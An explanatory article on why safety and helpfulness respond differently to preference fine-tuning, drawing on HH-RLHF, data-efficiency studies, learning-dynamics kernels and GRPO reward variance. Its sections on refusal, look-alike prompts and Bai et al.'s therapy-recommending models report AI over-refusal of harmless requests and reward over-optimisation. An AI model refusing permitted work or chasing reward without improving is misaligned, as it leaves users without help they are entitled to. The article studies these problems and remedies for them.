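# Why safety and helpfulness respond differently to preference fine-tuning

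## How models are trained to be helpful and harmless

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its main training. People, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of responses, and the training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Developers of chat assistants mostly use it to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked, and harmlessness, or safety, is how far it avoids causing or assisting harm. Neither has a natural unit, so in each study they mean whatever the raters or scoring models reward. Since 2022, researchers have argued that the two respond differently to the same training, and have usually described harmlessness as easier to instil.

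### Next-token prediction and imitation

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on the subject, describes generation as a loop: given the tokens so far, the model predicts the next one, and repeating the step builds up a completion. Write x for the user's prompt and y for a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The probability of the whole response is then a product:

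p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per token. All the training methods below use this logarithm, so we can ask where in a response a round of training made its changes.

In pretraining, the main training stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, it might answer, or it might add three more questions about laundry, since web pages contain both kinds of continuation.

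Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down by imitation. Someone writes or selects a good response to each prompt: for the jumper, instructions to blot the stain, use cold water and follow with a wool detergent; for the email account, a sentence or two declining to help. The model then trains on the loss

−log p(y | x)

for each example. Lowering this loss raises the probability of every token in the example response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It is the pretraining task again, on a small and carefully chosen set of texts.

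The imitation loss contains no information about which other responses would have been worse, or by how much. Good examples are also expensive to write, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can often judge which of two responses is better more easily than experts can write a good one. Models are therefore usually trained with SFT first and on comparisons afterwards.

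### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one of which a rater has marked as better. In the jumper example, the preferred response might give full instructions and warn that hot water shrinks wool, while the other only recommends washing it. In the email account example, the preferred response declines and the other gives working instructions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the next step is to train a reward model on many such pairs. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top, which turns a prompt and a response into a single score r(x, y). A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

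P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, the loss for one pair is

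−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points, and 0.02 when it leads by four. Further training therefore depends mostly on pairs with close scores, because pairs that the reward model already separates widely contribute little.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so adding five points to every response to the email request does not change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that comparisons therefore fix rewards only up to a shift that may vary from prompt to prompt. Stain-removal advice that scores 3 and a refusal that scores 3 on a different prompt may not be equally good. Because the absolute heights of helpfulness and harmlessness curves are not comparable, anyone who plots them together has to read each score against a baseline on its own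 prompts, such as the model's score before training.

### Raising the reward under a penalty

Once the reward model exists, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A model that chased the score without restraint would soon produce text unlike anything the raters had compared, where the scores mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting model. Writing p₀ for the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced, and p for the model in training, the quantity to maximise is

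average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀).

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average of log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) over responses sampled from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours responses that were unlikely under the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the starting model for the same gain in reward. The choice of β varies widely in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early and widely used study from the AI company Anthropic, set it at only 0.001 and thought that the penalty might be unnecessary.

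The objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by the exponential of reward over β:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the result as an exponential tilt of the starting model. Suppose the starting model refuses the email request 10% of the time and complies 90% of the time, and the reward model scores refusal two points higher. With β = 1, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, so the model refuses 45% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.41 nats. With β = 0.5, the factor is exp(4), about 55, so the model refuses 86% of the time, at a divergence of 1.58 nats. If the starting model had refused only 1% of the time,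 the same reward with β = 0.5 would have raised refusals to just 36%. How far training moves a behaviour therefore depends on how common the behaviour already was, as well as on the reward. Bhalla and colleagues think that a behaviour that is too rare after SFT is almost impossible to teach by later training without damaging other abilities.

A single score also has to combine several aims. If the reward is a sum of a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part, the exponential turns the sum into a product, and each part multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. Bhalla and colleagues derive this form by assuming that the rewarded properties are statistically independent, which may well not be true of helpfulness and harmlessness. Under this formula, a point of reward raises a response's probability by exactly the same factor regardless of whether the response earned it by being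 more useful or by being safer. The same applies to accidental properties, so if raters' choices happen to correlate with an apologetic tone, part of the reward goes to apologies.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

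r(x, y) = β log (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

In other words, one can read a reward off any trained model by asking how much more likely it makes a response than the starting model did. The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

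−log σ( β log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)) ).

Each response is measured by the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Lowering the loss raises the preferred response's ratio relative to the rejected response's. Both ratios start at one, so the loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. Each pair's effect on the model is weighted by the probability that the model's implicit reward gives to the wrong ordering. This weight starts at one half and falls below 2% by the time the implicit reward favours the preferred response by four points, at which point the pair has almost no further effect.

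In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this equivalence as dependent on an assumption that usually goes unstated. RLHF keeps sampling new responses from the model as it changes, whereas DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of response pairs, often written by an earlier model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the main risk for both methods lies where the preference data provide no coverage, because a model can gain reward there without improving. A finding about helpfulness and harmlessness under one method is therefore a reason to expect the same under the other, but does not establish it.

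### The two halves of HH-RLHF

Many studies that compare helpfulness and harmlessness use HH-RLHF, two separate datasets of comparisons that Bai and colleagues gathered from paid crowdworkers. For the helpfulness dataset, workers held open-ended conversations with a model, asked it for advice or help with a task, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and marked the more harmful response, so the other one counts as preferred. The instructions largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons.

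The collection came in three batches, each using different models to write the responses.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early assistant model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, showing the best-scored of several drafts (most often 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

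The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the data are close to equal in size only in the first batch. Almost all the comparisons between stronger responses concern helpfulness. The requests also differ. For example, nobody in the helpfulness half asked for help with a burglary. A researcher who trains one model on each half and compares them is therefore changing the prompts, the instructions to raters and, in part, the quality of the responses, as well as the goal.

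Developers still use the data because it comes already divided in two. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, count more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and over 500 public reward models trained on it. They chose it because the division let them train one reward model on each half and a third on both.

### Refusal and over-refusal

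A refusal is a response that declines the request. Refusal is a behaviour, while harmlessness is a score, and the two don't always go together. One response to the email question might decline to explain the break-in and suggest talking to the neighbour, while another might ignore the break-in and explain how people protect their own accounts. Raters could find both harmless, though only the first openly refuses.

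Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Linux process, where "kill" is the standard term for stopping a running program. A model that has learned to react to the word rather than to what the user wants will refuse to answer. Over-refusal makes a model less helpful without making it safer. A rise in refusals is therefore ambiguous unless we know which requests the model refused.

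### Four meanings of "asymmetry"

Researchers who describe harmlessness and helpfulness as asymmetric may be making any of four claims, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What a study has to compare |
|---|---|
| Speed: a model learns harmlessness faster | The number of examples or training steps, or the KL divergence, that each goal needs to reach a given share of its eventual gain |
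| Depth: a model learns harmlessness more shallowly | How much of the change in output probabilities falls on the first few tokens of a response, and how much on the rest |
| Persistence: harmlessness survives later training better, or worse | The share of each gain that remains after a further round of training aimed at another goal |
| Scoring: harmlessness looks different because of how studies score it | The same responses under different raters, scoring models or scales |

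How quickly a model learns a behavior, how much of its reply changes, and how long the change lasts can vary independently. A model might learn to refuse from a few hundred examples and still shift probabilities all the way through its replies. A change confined to the opening words might disappear in the next round of training, or it might last because that round didn't affect those words. A behavior learned slowly can also disappear.

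Researchers need to check separately whether scoring affects the measured differences in speed, depth and persistence. A judge that gives every refusal the top score would make harmlessness seem to stop improving early, even while the model was still getting better at telling harmful requests from innocent ones, so the apparent difference in speed would come from the judge. The same judge could not produce a difference in depth, because researchers can measure depth from token probabilities without rating the responses. A scoring rule can also exaggerate a real difference in speed or persistence.

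## How many examples each goal needs, and why refusal spreads from a few

Most of the evidence that models learn harmlessness quickly comes from supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs. Researchers mix varying numbers of refusals into the training data and count how often the model still gives a harmful answer. The evidence that helpfulness takes longer comes from separate studies with different tests, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

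### A thousand refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They took 20,000 ordinary instructions with good answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response, usually a refusal, written by GPT-3.5. Adding a few hundred of these pairs, about 3% of the data, made small open models substantially safer and hardly changed their scores on standard ability tests. When the data included too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests with alarming wording, such as "How can I kill weeds?"

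In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of safety examples more finely, from 600 to 1,800. They fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training, then tested each copy on 2,000 harmful requests and 500 harmless requests that look harmful.

| Safety examples | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless look-alikes |
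|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

The unsafe rate falls by almost two thirds between 600 and 1,000 examples, then by only 0.3 percentage points over the next 800. Over-refusal barely changes. Its highest and lowest figures differ by eight prompts out of 500.

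The table starts at 600 examples, when most of the learning may already have happened. The harmful test requests also come from the same dataset as the training examples, so the model may have learned that dataset's style of harmful request. Li and colleagues' main comparison is a harder test because it uses four separate safety benchmarks. In that comparison, training on all 19,000 examples from the same dataset instead of a random 2,400 lowered the average unsafe rate from 2.3% to 2.0% on the Llama model and from 5.1% to 2.8% on a Qwen model. With WildJailbreak, which includes many disguised harmful requests as well as harmless look-alikes, going from 2,400 examples to 262,000 lowered the rate from 17.7% to 10.8% on Llama and made almost no difference on Qwen. So the plateau at about 1,000 examples depends on the data and the model.

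The flat over-refusal column is even less reliable. In the main comparison, the Llama model trained on 2,400 examples from that first dataset refused an average of 52% of harmless requests across five benchmarks, compared with about 12% in the table. That comparison used different test prompts and a learning rate ten times as high.

### Refusal before preference training begins

If about a thousand imitation examples are enough, a model should already refuse before it sees any preference pairs. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) gave 60 openly harmful requests to copies of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, saved and released by its developers at each stage of training. The pretrained model refused hardly any, while the copy saved after SFT and every later copy refused nearly all of them. Labunets warns that the stages differ in data and objectives, so the comparison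 does not isolate the effect of any one of them. And once a model refuses nearly all of the 60 requests, the test can't measure further improvement.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) make a broader comparison by measuring many abilities on the same copies of a 405-billion-parameter model. They trained the model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

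| Score | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate in chat) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

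Safety responded to DPO much as several helpful skills did. After SFT, DPO barely changed safety, grade-school mathematics or factual recall, and it lowered scores on harder mathematics. The one large gain was in chat, where the AlpacaEval score rose by 19 points. In AlpacaEval, a language model picks the better of two responses, much as raters do when they produce preference pairs, so preference training mainly improved what it directly rewards.

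This evidence leaves open whether preference training could have taught refusal on its own. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report a case where it did not. They tried DPO three times on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that complied with almost every harmful request. In one attempt, each pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer the model itself had given. After training, the model's implicit reward ranked almost every training pair correctly, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. A later attempt with about 28,000 pairs from other sources also failed. SFT on 1,539 refusals, mixed with ordinary data, then raised the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from about 1–3% to 97.2% (of 218 requests).

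Menezes and colleagues point out that the DPO loss can fall to almost zero while both responses in a pair remain much less likely than the answer the model would give. The failure also fits Bhalla and colleagues' view that later training can hardly teach a behaviour that is too rare after SFT. However, this evidence comes from one small model, and the attempt that reached near-perfect accuracy ran for only 153 steps.

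A model can therefore quickly learn to refuse by imitation, but it may learn very slowly from preference pairs if it never refuses at the start. Models usually reach the preference stage having already learned to refuse, while they are still learning chat style. Measured from that point, helpfulness will rise further than harmlessness, even if the reward has no ceiling.

### Skills that keep growing

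For the other half of the comparison, researchers usually cite Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough. They did this separately for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

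P ∝ D^(1/b),

with a constant b fitted for each model and task. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. With b = 5, for instance, the factor is about 1.6, so a model that scored 20% after 100 examples would score 32% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the law has to break down eventually, but it held over the range they tested.

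Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. The mathematics examples all use the same layout, a chain of sub-questions followed by a marked final answer. Layout errors had stopped falling by 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

Raghavendra and colleagues challenged the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which format and style to use. The hypothesis comes from LIMA, a 2023 study that produced a capable chat model from 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples, then gave both the same mathematics test. The LIMA model answered 14.7% correctly, and the mathematics model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared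 their answers, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's less than 1% of the time. A helpfulness score based on such preferences can therefore level off early too, while the model is still getting most of the answers wrong.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the argument by defining it properly. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

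C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ.

The program may contain training examples, changes to the model's weights or just a prompt. Under the hypothesis, a pretrained model greatly shortens the program needed for many tasks that would otherwise require a very long one. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

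The pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. With a smaller model, accuracy on the same task kept rising until programs reached about six gigabytes. The researchers therefore see no conflict with the power laws. A little information can produce most of a model's improvement, while the last few points may require any amount, so how quickly a model seems to learn depends on the target score.

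### Refusing and deciding when to refuse

None of these researchers measured refusal and mathematics on the same scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure would allow it, but they did not include safety among their tasks. Comparisons usually set a falling failure rate for refusal against a rising success rate for mathematics. In Li and colleagues' table, the safe-response rate rises from 97.3% to 99.3% between 600 and 1,800 examples, which would look flat on an accuracy graph. But the unsafe rate falls by about three quarters over the same range, from 2.7% to 0.7%, which is hardly a plateau for someone who cares about the remaining failures.

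A bigger problem is that a model that refuses everything gets full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests, whereas no single reply would get full marks on a mathematics test. The safety tests mostly measure whether the model has adopted a certain form of reply that it could already write before any safety training. That makes them more like the count of layout errors in the mathematics experiment, which also stopped improving after very few examples.

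Telling harmful requests from harmless ones is the counterpart of reasoning, and models learn it more slowly. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,200 harmful requests with safe responses and 1,200 harmless look-alikes with useful answers. The model still refused an average of 28% of harmless requests across the five benchmarks and gave unsafe responses to 4.4% of harmful ones. Subtler harms also need far more examples than blatant ones. These studies show that a model quickly learns the form of a refusal, but they give much less reason to think it quickly learns when to refuse.

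### How training on one prompt changes another

It is still surprising that a thousand refusals are enough to cover every kind of harmful request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this and over-refusal by the same mechanism. It uses an equation from Ren and Sutherland's work on learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's output on another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this framework in detail.

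Before choosing a token, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let z(x) be the list of logits for the first token of the reply to prompt x. Suppose we train the model on prompt x with target y, say a harmful request and the first token of a refusal. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is

G(x, y) = p(x) − e(y),

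where p(x) lists the current probabilities and e(y) has a one for the target token and zeros elsewhere. Training moves the logits against this gradient, so the target goes up and the other tokens go down. To do so it has to change the model's weights θ. With learning rate η, the change is

Δθ = −η ∇z(x)ᵀ G(x, y),

where ∇z(x) records how each logit depends on each weight. Every other prompt runs through the same weights, so the logits for another prompt x′ move as well:

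Δz(x′) ≈ ∇z(x′) Δθ = −η K(x′, x) G(x, y), with K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ.

K is the kernel. It is large when the logits of the two prompts depend on the weights in similar ways, and near zero when they depend on different weights. The last step converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability:

Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

The matrix A(x′) subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, so that the probabilities still add up to one. The equation is an approximation that holds for small steps.

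Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry", and a learning rate of 1. The kernel multiplies every push by a single number: 1 for the harmful prompt itself, 0.8 for a harmless look-alike and 0.1 for a question about hurricanes. Before training, the model begins its reply with "Sorry" 10% of the time on the harmful prompt and 2% of the time on each of the other two. One step of training on the refusal raises these rates to 40% for the harmful prompt, 8% for the look-alike and 2.4% for the hurricane question, although the model trained only on the harmful prompt.

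Suppose we repeat this with a thousand harmful prompts. If they have high kernel values with one another, refusal learned on one carries over to the rest, including requests outside the training data. The targets are also nearly identical, so the updates add up. Mathematics examples have different targets, and raising the probability of the right token in one problem often doesn't help with the next. The exception is their shared layout, which models did learn from 100 examples. This contrast with mathematics follows from the equation, but Lu and colleagues did not test it.

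Ordinary examples push the model towards answering, and the kernel spreads that effect too, so the balance between refusals and ordinary examples should affect over-refusal. Menezes and colleagues kept the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful replies and varied only the share of general data in the mix. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% when general data made up 10% of the mix to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test request when the share was 30% or lower, and 87.5% to 93.8% of them at higher shares. The test set had only 34 harmless and 16 harmful prompts, so one response changes the over-refusal rate by about three points and the refusal rate on harmful requests by about six. The rise in over-refusal at 60% may therefore be noise.

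### Why look-alikes resemble harmful requests

Lu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. On five sets of harmful prompts, the two larger models then gave safe responses 95% and 93% of the time, and the smallest did so 72% of the time. The three models also refused between 21% and 34% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts written to sound harmful. Refusal rates on both kinds of prompt rose together during training.

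They also estimated the kernel on 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. Kernel values between harmful prompts and look-alikes were high from the start and changed little during training. Two example prompts suggest why. One asks what steps to take to eliminate jobs at a company, and the other asks how to go about terminating people the user does not like. Their wording and grammar overlap, and the difference in intent depends on a few words. Lu and colleagues conclude that the resemblance dates from pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning does not remove it.

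Other work supports the idea that the kernel is stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly constant.

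The measurements are less direct than the equation. The full kernel of a large model does not fit in memory, so Lu and colleagues approximate it and reduce it to one number, its overall size. That number measures how strongly two prompts affect each other, but not whether the effect makes refusal more likely. The harmful prompts and the look-alikes both came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts were written to share wording with harmful ones, so some of the similarity comes from the design of the test set. The analysis also covers only the first token of the reply.

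Refusal also spread beyond the look-alikes. In the smallest model, Lu and colleagues tracked the probability of refusing the prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms." It reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. They calculated it by adding up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, and some refusals may count twice because the list includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". The model still answered the question because it always chose the most likely token in these tests. With random sampling, it might occasionally have refused.

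### Pulling the two groups apart

If the kernel causes over-refusal, lowering it between harmful prompts and look-alikes should reduce over-refusal without making the model less safe. To lower it, Lu and colleagues added a stage before the safety training. They trained the model to give 500 harmful prompts and the 250 XSTest look-alikes different internal activations at a middle layer. The loss gives the most weight to pairs whose activations are still close together. This stage does not train the model to refuse or answer anything, and the layers above the chosen one stay frozen.

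Their argument for why this should work is a bound. Write h(x) for the activations at the chosen layer. With the later layers frozen, and assuming among other things that the model is approximately linear around this stage,

size of K(x′, x) ≤ c × h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + a small remainder,

where c is a constant and Q is a fixed matrix that weights the activations. Driving the activations apart lowers the right-hand side. That reduces how large the kernel can be, but doesn't guarantee that the kernel itself shrinks. They therefore measured it again, and found that the value between harmful prompts and look-alikes had dropped substantially while the others had changed little.

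The safety training that followed was the same as before. The table shows results without and with the extra stage.

| Model | Look-alikes refused, XSTest | Look-alikes refused, OR-Bench | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27% → 2% | 28% → 17% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 7% | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21% → 7% | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% |

The XSTest column overstates the method's benefit, since the extra stage used those same prompts. On OR-Bench, a separate set of 1,319 look-alikes, refusals fell by between two fifths and two thirds. Safety held up in the larger models and improved in the smallest. But when a language model compared the two larger models' new responses with those from the standard training, it chose the new ones only about 46% of the time, and Llama's accuracy fell by several points on two of the five multiple-choice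 tests.

This is good evidence that over-refusal depends on how well a model separates the two groups internally. It is weaker evidence for the kernel explanation, because better-separated activations would also make it easier for later layers to treat the groups differently, regardless of the kernel.

A stable kernel doesn't make over-refusal inevitable under ordinary fine-tuning either. Training on a look-alike with a useful answer makes the model more likely to answer similar prompts, through the same kernel. Li and colleagues added 1,200 such examples to 1,200 safety examples, and over-refusal on their own test set fell from 12.0% to 1.4%. The unsafe rate rose slightly, from 0.85% to 1.10%, as expected if willingness to answer also spreads to harmful prompts. When Lu and colleagues tried the same remedy with the XSTest look-alikes, it helped much less. Llama-3-8B still refused 41% of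 the OR-Bench prompts, the same as before. They trained on about a fifth as many look-alikes and tested on prompts from a different source.

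## Why a refusal can earn the top harmlessness score

A model can pick up the habit of refusing by imitation, but that doesn't explain why, in later training on a reward, its harmlessness score reaches the top early while its helpfulness score can still rise. Bai and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2022 while investigating what had gone wrong with some of their own models.

### Models that recommended therapy

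Early in the project, many of the RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which made them much less useful.

To find the cause, Bai and colleagues used a 52-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses in the helpfulness and harmlessness comparison data separately. They then trained a chat model of the same size against that reward model and regularly scored its replies to new prompts of both kinds. Its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed within the ordinary range of the comparison data, but its scores on harmlessness prompts settled in the upper tail, where the workers had compared few responses. This method compares each score only with those from its own dataset, so the two scales don't need to have the same zero.

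Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness. They thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on a harmful prompt. A model only has to recognise harmful requests to use that reply correctly. No single reply would work as well for helpfulness, because a question about tax and a question about wool jumpers need different answers.

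The score distributions show the results for helpfulness and harmlessness in one training run, but they don't show that canned refusals caused the difference. Bai and colleagues offered that as an intuitive explanation and did not test it separately.

### What the comparisons left out

Bai and colleagues saw a problem with using more harmlessness data as a remedy. If refusing is the least harmful thing a model can do, refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on. They thought a better reply to a harmful request would explain why the request is harmful, and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. They called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator".

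The red-teaming comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid, but gave it little guidance on what an excellent reply would look like. Each choice identified the better response in a pair, but the conversation then continued from the more harmful one. After the first turn, the model was usually replying in a conversation that had already gone wrong.

Workers continued the helpfulness conversations from the better response, which moved those conversations toward more helpful responses. The later batches contained stronger responses, nearly all about helpfulness, and were harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with the workers on 74% of held-out pairs from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. The harmlessness data had no comparable set of responses at the top of its range.

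High scores were also less reliable in general. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split the comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained chat models against one reward model and checked them with the other. The two reward models' scores were similar early in training, but later the one used only for checking gave lower scores. A very high harmlessness score may therefore partly reflect the reward model's errors.

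Their immediate remedy was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which they say partly solved the problem. This doesn't teach the model a better way to refuse, so they planned to collect harmlessness data in which workers choose the best response. They had already found that people make mistakes when asked to provoke harm and pick the least harmful reply at the same time, so the new task would need clearer instructions. They also suggested that penalising bad behaviour more heavily than the raw score does might help, but did not try it.

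### Eight replies with the same score

Reinforcement learning needs differences between scores. This is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several replies to one prompt and compares them with one another. Each reply gets an advantage,

A = (its score − the group's average score) / (the group's standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely.

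Suppose a model writes eight replies to a request for help breaking into a neighbour's email account and eight to the question about wine on a wool jumper. It refuses the email request all eight times.

| Request | Scores | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email break-in | 0.9 for all eight | 0.9 | 0 for all eight |
| Wine stain | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | −1.4, −0.9, −0.9, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.8 |

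The replies about the stain get different scores, so the model learns which kinds to produce more or less often. It learns nothing from the refusals, which all get the same score even if one is curt and another is kind and informative. Bai and colleagues used an older method, PPO, which compares each score with a separate model's prediction. Once that prediction is accurate, identical scores also give PPO nothing to reinforce.

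For rewards that can only be 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the strength of a prompt's training signal is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of replies. If k of G replies succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. With eight replies, it is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.33 when one does, and zero when all or none do.

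Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out how often a group contains both safe and unsafe replies. If each reply is safe with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For eight replies, this chance is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.9 and 8% when p is 0.99. A model that already refuses reliably therefore learns little from further harmful prompts. But the chance is also 8% when p is 0.01, so a flat harmlessness curve can mean that the model is nearly always safe or nearly always unsafe.

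When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a safe-or-unsafe reward, half the groups of eight replies contained no safe reply. In their main comparison, ordinary GRPO lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard safety test, only from 38% to 33%. Their method lowered it to 3%. Among other changes, it also trains the model to imitate a safe reply to each harmful prompt. Similarly, the small Portuguese model learned to refuse from imitation after preference pairs had failed.

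The size of the differences matters too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower limit on how long training takes to raise the reward by a given amount. The limit grows as

V^(−1/3),

where V is the average variance of the scores among replies that the starting model would write. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long, even if the reward model ranks every pair of replies correctly. To test this, they squeezed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward closer together without changing their order. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the squeezed scores improved much more slowly than copies trained with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the model's own replies correctly.

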